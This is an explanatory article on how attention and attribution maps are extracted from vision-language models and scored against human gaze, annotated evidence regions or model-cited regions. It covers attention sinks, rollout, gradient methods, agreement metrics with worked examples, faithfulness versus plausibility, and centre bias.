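# Agreement between the attention maps of vision-language models and human or model-cited evidence regions

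## What is compared when a model's attention is checked against evidence?

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes an image and text as input and produces an output, usually more text. Researchers can extract a map of the image from the model, shaded by how much weight the model gave each part when producing its answer. They compare this map with a separate record of where the evidence for the answer lies. Agreement is the measured spatial similarity between the map and the record.

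In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) asked people questions about a photograph of someone playing a racket game. People looked at the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and at the player and the racket when asked "Which game is being played?" A model can also answer the question about the surface, and its attention map may cover the floor, the player, or an empty corner of the picture. A map that covers the floor seems reassuring, but researchers disagree about how much, partly because they compare different things under the same name.

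The task in this example is visual question answering (VQA), in which a system is given an image and a written question and must answer accurately in ordinary language. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed this open-ended form of the task in *VQA* and supplied about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. VQA suits the study of attention better than captioning does, because a passable caption needs only a rough idea of the scene, while a question is about a particular part of it, often a background detail. Many answers are also only a few words long, so a program can score them automatically. Each question can therefore have two scores, one for the answer and one for the attention map, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

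### How a model weights the parts of an image

Most current models begin by cutting the image into a grid of squares called patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the 2020 paper that describes the vision transformer, gives the number of patches as N = HW/P² for an image of H by W pixels and patches P pixels on a side. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches therefore has a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 patches. The network processes the patches as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence.

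Each unit in such a sequence is a token, a list of numbers that stands for a fragment of text or a piece of the image. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes how a multimodal language model, a vision-language model built on a large language model, gets from an image to an answer. An image encoder turns the patches into tokens, and a connector converts these into image tokens that the language model can accept. The image tokens are placed before the question's tokens, and the language model generates the answer one token at a time. In some models each image token still corresponds to one patch, but in others the connector blends the patches into a fixed number of new tokens, so making an attention map requires tracing those tokens back to the patches in the grid.

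The language model consists of layers, a stack of processing stages that each revise the tokens in turn. Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from other tokens, and *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) sets out the version that these models use. The token under revision has a query, and each token that it can draw on has a key and a value; all of these are lists of numbers. The model multiplies the query with each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights:

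aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

Here q is the query, kᵢ the key of token i, and d the length of the key. The weights are all positive and sum to 1. If three patches had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then adds up the values in those proportions, so an attention weight is the fraction of a patch's value that goes into the mixture at that point in the network.

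Every layer of a model contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and produce different weights. The example image classifier in *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 sets of weights for a single image. To compare a model's attention with evidence, researchers must choose among these sets or combine them. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages all the heads within a layer, whereas *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) uses only two heads from one layer of a 36-layer model.

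In a multimodal language model, the attention weights sum to 1 across text and image tokens together, so more attention to the words of the question leaves less for the image. Liu and colleagues found that the average image token received less attention than the average text token at every depth of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A map that rescales the image weights for display shows how the image's share was divided but not how small that share was.

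### Attention maps and attribution maps

An attention map shows the attention weights, which the model calculates while producing its answer, over the grid of image patches. An attribution map looks similar, but it scores each patch by its estimated effect on the output. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, similarly distinguish "active" attention, which reweights information while the model runs, from "passive" maps, which identify the visual features that drive the output without changing how the model processes the image.

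In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) measure effect with an attribution method that divides the image into small regions and looks for those that score well on two tests. The model's words should stay probable when it receives only these regions, and become improbable when it receives only the rest of the image. For the photograph of the player, the method would test whether the model still names the surface when it receives only the floor, and when the floor is missing. Chen and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, object that maps built from a network's intermediate activity lack a direct causal link between input and output. The distinction between attention and effect still holds, because a patch can carry a high attention weight and make no difference to the answer, for instance when later layers do not use what it contributed.

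The categories overlap in practice. Some methods multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when that weight changes slightly. The result partly records the model's calculation and partly estimates the weight's effect on the output.

### What the map is compared with

A *human attention map* records behaviour. Christian and colleagues used an eye tracker to follow the gaze of 49 people, some of whom described a whole scene while others said what one person in it was paying attention to. Eye tracking is expensive at scale, so Das and colleagues built the VQA-HAT dataset by giving people a blurred image and having them use a mouse to sharpen the parts that would help to answer a question. Both kinds of map can include regions people explored while searching, as well as the evidence they found. They also don't define one correct region. Das and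 colleagues point out that if a picture shows a cat, any region that includes the cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?"

An *annotated evidence region* is a box or outline that an annotator draws around whatever they judge is needed to answer the question. Everything inside the region counts equally, and a box around the floor would probably include the player's feet. Boxes can also be very small. Of the 4,370 questions that Zhang and colleagues used from TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in photographs, 773 had an answer box that covered less than 0.5% of the image. An area of 0.5% is slightly smaller than one patch in a 14-by-14 grid, so a map on that grid could not trace the box's outline even if the model had weighted exactly the right spot.

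A *cited region* is a box, a point or a named object that the model gives as support for its answer. The model in *GazeVLM* (2026), for example, outputs a box around the part of the image it has identified as relevant to a question such as "Which direction is the river flowing relative to the clock tower?" Other models only mention objects in their written reasoning. Berger and colleagues pass each step of that reasoning to a grounding model, a separate program that finds the objects a phrase refers to, and use the boxes it returns. These boxes can be wrong because the vision-language model named the wrong object or because the grounding model located the right object incorrectly.

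The terms used in published papers blur these differences. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, prompted GPT-4o to predict where visual attention would fall in a scene and turned its replies into maps. The "model attention" in their title is therefore the model's stated prediction and doesn't involve attention weights. It is not quite a cited region either, because the model was not defending an answer. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models to point to the places they would examine in a scene, and separately extracted attention weights from their layers. The stated points matched human gaze better than the weights did. Readers of a claim that a model has human-like attention therefore need to know whether the researchers measured stated locations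 or attention weights.

### Why researchers make the comparison

The most common reason for this comparison is to check grounding, meaning whether an answer comes from the image. A model can often guess instead. For example, if most photographs of a sport in its training data show the same playing surface, it can name that surface without using the floor in the image. A correct guess raises the accuracy score just as a grounded answer does, but an attention map that misses the floor entirely would at least raise the suspicion that the model guessed.

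Other researchers want to explain a model's answers to the people who rely on them, for instance in medicine or driving. Ayyar and colleagues use human gaze as a proxy for what viewers will find easy to interpret, and prefer attention maps that resemble it.

A third group uses models as a tool for studying vision. Christian and colleagues trained four small captioning models on the same data, varying only the component that processes the image and the component that writes the text, to find out which component brings a model's attention closer to human gaze. Zhang asked whether attention that shifts with the viewer's goal, as human attention does, can arise in a system not trained on gaze. In these studies, a mismatch with human attention is as informative as a match and does not need to be fixed.

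A reference region can also serve as a training target. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a model when its map aligns with boxes drawn by annotators, and Berger and colleagues reward alignment with the regions that the model's own reasoning mentions. This training makes agreement less useful as a check, because a high score is weaker evidence about a model trained to achieve it than about one trained only to answer.

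The reference an attention map is compared with should depend on the purpose of the comparison. Human gaze is the natural choice for a psychologist, but an auditor checking whether the necessary evidence received any weight has little use for the other places people looked before finding it.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is easily confused with its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output.

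Suppose a model answers "clay" and its map covers the floor. The map is plausible because a person would look there too, but it would be just as plausible if the model had ignored the floor and guessed. If a model instead infers the surface from the racket and its map covers the racket, most viewers would find the map odd, but it is faithful because it shows what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes case, in which a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will believe it.

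Comparing an attention map with human references measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often quantify plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators, and scoring a map against a box does the same. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels, because an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and human labels bring in people's views of what the model *should* have done. Even an objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful, since a model may reach the same conclusion through different reasoning (*Benchmarking Faithfulness*, 2023). Comparing an attention map with a region the model cites tests whether the two are consistent, but both come from the same model and could be consistent while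 both are misleading.

Tests of faithfulness usually intervene on the input. The researcher masks the patches that a map ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence drops, or starts from a degraded image and restores those patches first. Ayyar and colleagues scored seven mapping methods on photographs of Mexican buildings, using both human gaze and these interventions. One method, AttnLRP, came last on one measure of similarity to gaze. The two interventions gave different results for it, as it came third when the researchers removed patches and last when they inserted them. The removal ranking deserves little weight, however, because the differences between methods were small next to the variation between images. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, that each test relies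 on its own assumptions, and that how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem.

Agreement does not directly measure whether an answer is correct or whether the model relied on the region in question. Liu and colleagues show an error in which a model linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the words often occur together in its training text. The attention map for that answer was still on the correct part of the image.

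## How is a map of image regions obtained from a model?

The earliest attention models for visual question answering produce a map in the course of answering, so researchers have little to extract. Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, rescaled each picture to 448 by 448 pixels and passed it through a convolutional network, an older kind of image encoder. The network returned a 14-by-14 grid of vectors, one for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. A separate network turned the question into a single vector. The model then scored every region against the question and converted the scores into weights:

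hᵢ = tanh(W_V vᵢ + W_Q q + b)

pᵢ = exp(w·hᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(w·hⱼ + c)

Here vᵢ is the vector for region i, q is the question vector, and the model learns W_V, W_Q, w, b and c during training. The 196 weights sum to 1 and form the attention map when laid out on the grid.

The map is easy to interpret because the image affects the answer only through a sum of the region vectors, weighted by the map: ṽ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ. The model adds the question vector to get u = ṽ + q, then chooses its answer from u. A region with a weight near zero therefore contributes almost nothing. However, the convolutional network has already mixed some of the surrounding picture into each region's vector, which complicates the interpretation.

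Even this model can have more than one map, because its two-layer version repeats the scoring step with u in place of q. For the question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", the first layer spread its weight over the bicycle, the basket and the dogs in it, and the second narrowed it to the dogs. Adding the second layer raised accuracy from 28.9% to 29.3% on DAQUAR-ALL, a set of questions about mostly indoor scenes, and a third brought no further improvement. Anyone comparing the two-layer model's attention with people's would have to choose which layer's map to use.

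### Answer-to-image attention

A multimodal language model has dozens of layers with many heads each, and every token in the text has its own attention weights. Zhang and colleagues reduce these to a map in three steps. They begin at the position where the model is about to generate its answer, and record how much weight that position gives to each image token in each head. They then average over the H heads of a layer:

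ā_m(t) = (1/H) Σ_h a_m,h(t)

where a_m,h(t) is the weight on image token t in head h of layer m. In LLaVA-1.5, whose connector converts each patch's token separately, this average is already a map. In BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, whose connectors blend the patches, each image token has attention weights of its own over the patches. The third step multiplies the two sets of weights:

S_m,k(i) = Σ_t ā_m(t) · c_k(t, i)

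where c_k(t, i) is the weight that image token t gives to patch i in layer k of the connector, again averaged over heads.

Suppose the answer position gives 0.3 of its attention to one image token and 0.1 to another. The first token drew on three patches in the proportions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second in the proportions 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The patches then score 0.26, 0.05 and 0.09. These scores add up to 0.4, the share of attention that went to the image. The rest went to text.

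The result is still many maps, one for each pairing of a language-model layer with a connector layer. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL have 32 maps each. BLIP-2 has 144, from 24 language-model layers and 6 connector layers, and InstructBLIP has 192.

The calculation also stops at the output of the image encoder and treats each output token as if it still represented its original patch. But the encoder's own attention layers add information from elsewhere in the image to each token, so the information in the token behind a bright patch on the map may come only partly from that patch.

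The map also depends on the answer position from which the attention is taken. At the first position, the model generates the informative word if its answer is "clay", but only "The" if its answer is "The surface is clay", where "clay" comes three words later. Researchers can avoid this problem by prompting for one-word answers or by taking the map at the informative word, but maps from full-sentence and one-word answers are not directly comparable.

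### Attention sinks and registers

Maps made this way often have bright patches in places unrelated to the question. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that these patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed in the same places whichever word the map was for. In one picture, the maps for "knife" and "cup" had the same irrelevant patches. The cause therefore had to lie in the patches' own tokens rather than in the words.

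In the lists of numbers that make up the irrelevant tokens, Kang and colleagues found extreme values at particular positions, and the positions were the same ones that have extreme values in the marker that opens every text. Language models give that marker a great deal of attention although it carries almost no meaning, a pattern that researchers call an attention sink. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the positions are 1415 and 2533. The team scored each token by the size of its larger value at these positions, relative to the typical size of its values:

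φ(x) = max(|x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃|) / √(mean of x²)

An image token with a score of 20 or more counted as a visual attention sink. Most sinks were in the background.

Kang and colleagues tested whether these tokens mattered by blocking the text tokens from receiving anything from the sinks. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a large drop. A high weight can have so little effect because attention multiplies the weight by the token's value vector. If a sink has a weight of 0.20 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.02, while an ordinary patch with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.1. The attention map would show the sink as four times brighter, although the patch contributed five times as much. When Kang and colleagues measured the contributions, they found that sinks contributed much less than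 other image tokens.

At least some of the attention to sinks is useful. In a further experiment, the team moved 60% of the weight on sink tokens, in both text and image, to the remaining image tokens. Accuracy on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are absent, rose from 84.8% to 85.9% when they did this only in heads that already concentrated on image content. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce responses and scored zero. A plausible explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so even when the head has nothing relevant to add, the weight has to go somewhere, and a token that contributes little is a harmless place for it.

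*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes a related behavior in image encoders. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper for the observation that Transformers may use several tokens as registers, which collect information about the whole image. The paper's remedy is to give the encoder extra tokens for this purpose so that it does not use patch tokens instead. Unlike a sink, which contributes little, a register may contribute a lot, but its position on the map is misleading because its contribution describes the whole scene.

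In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues suggest that some irrelevant patches are bright because they share textures or edges with the evidence, and so end up with similar tokens and similar weights. This may account for some stray bright patches, but unlike the sink account, it does not explain why the same patches stay bright for unrelated words. To remove stray patches, Liu and colleagues use a filter that finds any patch more than ten times as bright as its brightest neighbour and replaces its value with the average of the surrounding patches. The filter removes an isolated sink but misses two equally bright ones side by side, because each is the other's brightest neighbour.

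### Relative attention

Zhang and colleagues remove unwanted patches by comparison. They run the model twice on the same image, once with the question q and once with a generic instruction q′, "Write a general description of the image." They then divide one map by the other, patch by patch:

R(i) = S(i; q) / S(i; q′)

If a background patch receives 0.10 in both runs, its relative attention is 1. If a floor patch receives 0.02 when the question is about the surface and 0.005 when the model describes the scene, its relative attention is 4. The ordinary map would show the background patch as brighter. Zhang and colleagues used these ratios to test whether models favour the correct region in TextVQA, including when they answer wrongly.

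After division, the values no longer sum to 1, so they don't show how much attention a region received. A patch whose weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 has a ratio of 5 and outranks the floor, although its weight is negligible in both runs. The generic instruction may also favour the main subject of a photograph, since a description usually covers it. If the question is about that subject too, division can remove some of the attention that the researcher wanted to see. Relative attention therefore measures what is specific to the question, which can differ from what the model used to answer it.

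### Choosing layers and heads

Attention maps differ a good deal between a model's layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Liu and colleagues found that the first layer spread its image attention almost evenly. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention and showed no clear spatial pattern, while layers 16 to 26 had sparse, concentrated attention that often fell on the annotated evidence. To select layers for their method, they used about 100 questions with annotated evidence regions, scored each layer by how reliably it ranked evidence patches above the others, and kept the best 10% of layers.

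This procedure finds informative layers, but Liu and colleagues chose those layers because they agree with annotated regions, so high agreement with similar regions afterwards is partly a result of the choice. Their plots show every layer, so they do not have this problem.

Attention can also be averaged across all layers instead of taken from one. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods with relative attention. They used the map to crop the image around the likely evidence, then gave the model both the crop and the original image. With LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, accuracy was 55.17% with one selected layer and 55.45% with the average of all layers. With InstructBLIP, the selected layer did slightly better, at 45.44% against 44.40%. The choice between the two methods made little difference for finding a rough area to crop, but it could matter more for a comparison that depends on the exact shape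 of the map.

Heads vary even more than layers, and the usual practice of averaging them can hide a model's best maps. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that locate objects. It gave models an image with a phrase describing one object in it, and took the attention from the last token of the phrase. The averaged map of LLaVA-1.5-7B was sparse and noisy, but a few heads, such as head 24 of layer 14, repeatedly marked the object described.

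The team selected these "localisation heads" with two criteria. The first was the total weight a head gave to the image, which had to exceed a threshold (0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B). Most heads failed this. The second was how tightly the weight was clustered. They marked every patch with above-average weight, joined marked patches that touched, and calculated

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of marked patches in cluster C. A map with one cluster has a spatial entropy of 0, and a map with four equal clusters has an entropy of about 1.39. For each of 1,000 image–phrase pairs they noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and they kept the three heads that appeared most often.

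They then smoothed the three maps, added them together, and drew a box around the brightest area. On RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each pick out one object in a photograph, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half of their combined area. LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 86.5% on the validation set with no extra training. Shikra-7B, a comparable model fine-tuned to give locations, scored 87.0%, and the best earlier method that needed no training scored 65.0%. Larger specialised models scored higher, up to 92.8%.

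The researchers selected the heads without using the annotated boxes, which makes this result more convincing than if they had picked the heads that best matched the boxes. However, neither criterion concerns the object described. A head that always put its weight on a single sink could satisfy both, so the evidence for localisation heads has to come from their measured overlap with the objects. Using the same heads for every image was essential. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, a fixed set of three heads scored 87.2%, while choosing the three most suitable heads for each image scored only 67.4%.

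Average overlap with the object's outline across ten models rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five. Averaging all the heads in a layer could therefore plausibly hide accurate localisation by individual heads. However, the heads may be less accurate on questions than on descriptive phrases, because a question may not name the region that holds the evidence. They also made errors on descriptive phrases. Given a row of bananas and the phrase "third from right", one head marked both the third banana and the fourth.

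### Attention rollout

All the maps described so far use attention from one stage of the model or an average over several stages. By the later layers, however, each token has absorbed information from others, so attention to the token at one position may reflect information that came from other positions. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input.

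A layer adds the result of attention to what a token already contained, so part of every token passes through unchanged. Rollout represents this by averaging the attention matrix W, a table of the weights between all pairs of tokens, with the identity matrix I, in which each token gives all its weight to itself. It then multiplies the layers together:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

rollout = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A₁

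The multiplication takes the product of the weights along each path from an input token to the answer and adds up these products.

Rollout, which combines attention across layers, can rank patches differently from a map of a single layer. Suppose that in the second of two layers, the answer token gives 0.8 of its attention to patch A and 0.2 to patch B. A map of that layer gives A four times the weight of B. In the first layer, A's token gives 0.8 of its attention to B and 0.2 to itself, B's token attends only to itself, and the answer token divides its attention equally between the patches. Rollout then gives A about 0.37 and B about 0.39, with the remainder on the answer token itself, so it ranks B first.

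Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word of a sentence in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared those changes with the raw attention weights and with rollout. In the last layer, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller on a sentiment model, where they used gradients instead of blanking out words and the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13.

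They also warn that rollout needs adjusting for models in which each token can attend only to earlier ones, because it otherwise favours tokens near the start of the input. The language models in multimodal systems work this way, and they usually receive the image row by row, before the question. An unadjusted rollout map could therefore favour the top of the image whatever the question.

Even with this adjustment, rollout remains an approximation. It assumes that layers combine linearly, and it ignores the values that the attention weights multiply, so it cannot discount attention sinks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies the method to regression models and also distinguishes what rollout tracks from the exact evolution of a network's internal states.

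### Maps that use gradients

Rollout also gives the same map for every possible output, which limits its use in explaining why a model answered "clay" rather than "grass". Gradient methods instead start from a particular output and calculate how its score would respond to small changes inside the network.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017 for convolutional networks, weights the features in a deep layer using the gradients of the chosen class's score, so a feature counts for more if raising it would raise that score. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) credit Grad-CAM with giving different maps for different classes, but note that the maps are coarse because it uses only the deepest layers, which have low spatial resolution.

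Their own method keeps rollout's multiplication across layers and changes what goes into it. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen output and passes this backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each operation so that the total stays constant. Every attention weight then has both a relevance R and a gradient ∇A, and each layer contributes

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

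where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout can't separate contributions for and against a decision, and so may highlight tokens whose effects should have cancelled out. Raw attention has the same weakness, because its weights are never negative. In one model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, examined, removing the regions with the most attention sometimes made it *more* confident in its answer.

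A later method by Chefer's group, Generic Attention Attribution, is simpler. It leaves out the relevance scores and multiplies the attention weights themselves by their gradients. Zhang and colleagues use a similar product for multimodal language models. They take v, the logarithm of the probability of the model's most likely first answer token, and calculate

Ã = A ⊙ max(0, ∇A v)

for the attention in the language model and, where there is one, the connector. They then combine the two as in answer-to-image attention. A sink with a weight of 0.20 and a gradient of 0.01 falls to 0.002, while a floor patch with a weight of 0.05 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.025. The gradient thus does some of the work of relative attention, without a second run on a generic instruction.

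A map can also be made without using attention. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly v responds to each pixel and averaged the results within patches. Gradients were sometimes high in areas of plain colour, such as a blue sky, so the researchers first used an edge filter to suppress areas without detail. The filtered map therefore reflects both the model's sensitivity and the researchers' judgement about where evidence is likely to be.

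A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so a gradient-weighted map can still be wrong about the effect of completely removing a patch, which is a large change. The map also has the problem of the first answer token, because a gradient calculated for "The" gives little information about "clay".

### Why the choice has to be stated

These differences change measured agreement with people, as Ayyar and colleagues showed with their image classifier for Mexican buildings. They scored each method by how well its maps separated the places people looked at from the rest of the image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grad-CAM scored 0.573, rollout 0.702, and the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues 0.752.

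Their own variant of rollout, which keeps the heads separate and discards all but unusually high values, scored 0.773, and 0.807 with gradients added. It arbitrarily links each head to the head with the same number in the next layer, so the improvement may come more from the filtering. Scores varied widely between images, with standard deviations from about 0.13 to 0.20 for these methods, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. Still, with the same model and images, a researcher using Grad-CAM would have reported that the classifier barely resembled its human viewers, while one using the best variant would have reported a strong resemblance.

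A model therefore has more than one possible attention map. Researchers who report an agreement score should state the layer and head (or how they averaged them), the token they took the attention from, the method (including any division, filtering or smoothing), and how they made these choices. Picking a layer or head because it matches annotated evidence shows that the model contains a map resembling the evidence. This is a weaker finding than agreement in a map chosen before anyone looked at the annotations.

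## How is agreement scored, and what can distort the score?

Researchers can score the agreement between an attention map and a reference in several ways, and the same map can score well on one measure and poorly on another. Suppose a model divides an image into a 3-by-3 grid of patches, numbered row by row, so patch 3 is the top right corner and patch 6 is directly below it. An annotator has marked patches 3 and 6 as the evidence, and a group of people has supplied a human attention map.

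| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model attention | .30 | .05 | .20 | .04 | .10 | .15 | .03 | .06 | .07 |
| Human map | .01 | .05 | .40 | .015 | .12 | .30 | .005 | .03 | .07 |
| Evidence | | | yes | | | yes | | | |

The evidence receives 0.35 of the model's attention, but the brightest patch is patch 1, in the opposite corner, where people hardly looked. Suppose patch 1 is an attention sink that would be bright for any question.

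### Scores for a marked region

The *pointing game* uses only the brightest point of the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it to test whether a classifier's map for one object lands on that object when the picture contains others. A peak inside the annotated region is a hit, and accuracy over many images is

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

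In the example, the peak is patch 1, so the result is a miss, and the attention on patches 3 and 6 does not affect the score. *Grad-CAM* (2016 preprint) notes that the pointing game measures only precision. A map that peaks on one corner of a large object scores the same as a map that covers the whole object.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) compares two areas:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of patches selected from the map and B is the evidence. The two brightest patches are 1 and 3. One of them is in the evidence, and A and B together cover three patches, so the IoU is 1/3, or 0.33. The result depends heavily on how many patches the researcher selects. It would be 0 with one patch, 0.67 with three and 0.50 with four. IoU is best suited to models that output a box, as many do when they cite a region, because nobody has to choose a cutoff.

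*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch has a higher weight than a randomly chosen patch from the rest of the image. Liu and colleagues calculate it as

AUROC = (1 / |P⁺||P⁻|) · Σ Σ 1(aᵢ > aⱼ)

where P⁺ is the set of evidence patches, P⁻ is the set of other patches, and the sums count every pair in which evidence patch i outranks other patch j. The example has 2 × 7 = 14 pairs. Patch 3 outranks six of the seven other patches, all except patch 1, and so does patch 6. The AUROC is therefore 12/14, or 0.86. It would still be 0.86 if patch 1 took 90% of the attention, provided that the order stayed the same.

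The *attention ratio* does register the amount of attention. Zhang and colleagues, in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, add up the attention inside the annotated box and divide it by the average for all boxes of that size in the image:

ratio = S(B) / mean of S(B′) over all positions B′

The evidence box in the example is one patch wide and two high, and it fits the grid in six positions. The attention totals are 0.34, 0.15 and 0.35 for the three upper positions and 0.07, 0.16 and 0.22 for the three lower ones. Their average is 1.29/6 = 0.215. The evidence box's total is 0.35, so the ratio is 0.35/0.215 = 1.63. A ratio of 1 would mean that the box received an average amount of attention for its size. Zhang and colleagues do the same calculation with relative attention instead of raw weights.

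### Scores for human attention

A human attention map has no clear inside and outside, so researchers often compare the order of the patches. *Spearman rank correlation* does this with

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of patch i, and n is the number of patches. From brightest to dimmest, the model's order is 1, 3, 6, 5, 9, 8, 2, 4, 7, and the human order is 3, 6, 5, 9, 2, 8, 4, 1, 7. Patch 1 is first in one list and eighth in the other, which contributes 7² = 49. Patch 2 is two places apart and contributes 4, and patches 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 are one place apart and contribute 1 each. The total is 58, so ρ = 1 − 348/720 = 0.52.

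Without patch 1, only patches 2 and 8 differ in rank, by one place each. The sum of squared rank differences falls to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/504 = 0.98, so this one sink caused nearly all the disagreement.

Das and colleagues chose a rank correlation because a temperature setting can make a model's weights more peaked or more even without changing their order. But rank correlation counts the dimmest patches as much as the brightest. On a 14-by-14 grid with four evidence patches, most of the score comes from the order of the other 192. Rank correlation also ignores how concentrated a map is. In the study by Christian and colleagues, the two models whose maps had the highest rank correlation with gaze spread their attention over the equivalent of about 195 of 196 patches, whereas people's gaze covered the equivalent of 18 to 26.

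*Normalised scanpath saliency* (NSS) suits eye-tracking data that consist of separate fixations, the points where the gaze rested. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, give it as

NSS = (1/N) Σ (a(fₖ) − μ) / σ

where a(fₖ) is the map's value at fixation k, N is the number of fixations, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole map. The example map has a mean of 0.111 and a standard deviation of 0.085. If a person looked once at patch 3 and once at patch 6, the two values would be 1.05 and 0.46, and the NSS would be 0.75. Chance is 0. Unlike AUROC, NSS falls when a model puts more weight on irrelevant patches, because that weight changes the mean and the standard deviation.

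The table below gives all six scores for the example, with and without the sink. For the attention ratio, removing the sink means setting the weight of patch 1 to zero, because the boxes need a complete grid.

| Score | Reference it suits | With patch 1 | Without patch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Annotated or cited region | miss | hit |
| IoU of the top two patches | Annotated or cited box | 0.33 | 1.00 |
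| AUROC over patches | Annotated region | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Attention ratio | Annotated box | 1.63 | 2.12 |
| Spearman correlation | Human attention map | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| NSS | Fixation points | 0.75 | 1.57 |

This model is close to the annotator by AUROC but wrong by the pointing game, so reporting only one of the two metrics would hide the disagreement between them.

### Centre bias

People tend to look near the middle of a picture, and photographers tend to put their subject there. A map that is bright in the middle of every image therefore agrees with people to some extent without using the image. Bylinskii and colleagues measured this effect with the gaze of 39 people on 300 photographs. They used AUC, which is calculated like AUROC but with fixated pixels in place of evidence patches. A fixed central blob scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for a map made from one person's gaze on the same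 picture. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) notes that some models got much higher AUC scores just by adding weight to the centre or cutting off the borders.

*Shuffled AUC* controls for this by comparing the fixated pixels with the places where people looked in other images, which are mostly central. Ordinary AUC compares them with pixels from anywhere in the image, many of them near the edges. A central blob is about equally bright in both sets of fixated places, so its shuffled AUC should be 0.5. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, it fell to 0.51, while the map from one person's gaze scored 0.64.

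*Partial correlation* removes the part of the agreement that a central map could account for:

ρ(m,h | c) = (ρ_mh − ρ_mc · ρ_hc) / √((1 − ρ_mc²)(1 − ρ_hc²))

Here m is the model's map, h the human map and c the central map. Suppose the model and human maps correlate at 0.50, and each correlates with the central map at 0.60. The partial correlation is (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.22, so more than half of the apparent agreement came from the shared preference for the middle. For each image, Christian and colleagues built the central map from people's gaze on the other 199 images. Their four models' maps still agreed with gaze after the correction, though less than before. Das and colleagues instead dropped every human map that correlated positively with a central map. This method is simple but leaves only the questions whose evidence is away from the centre.

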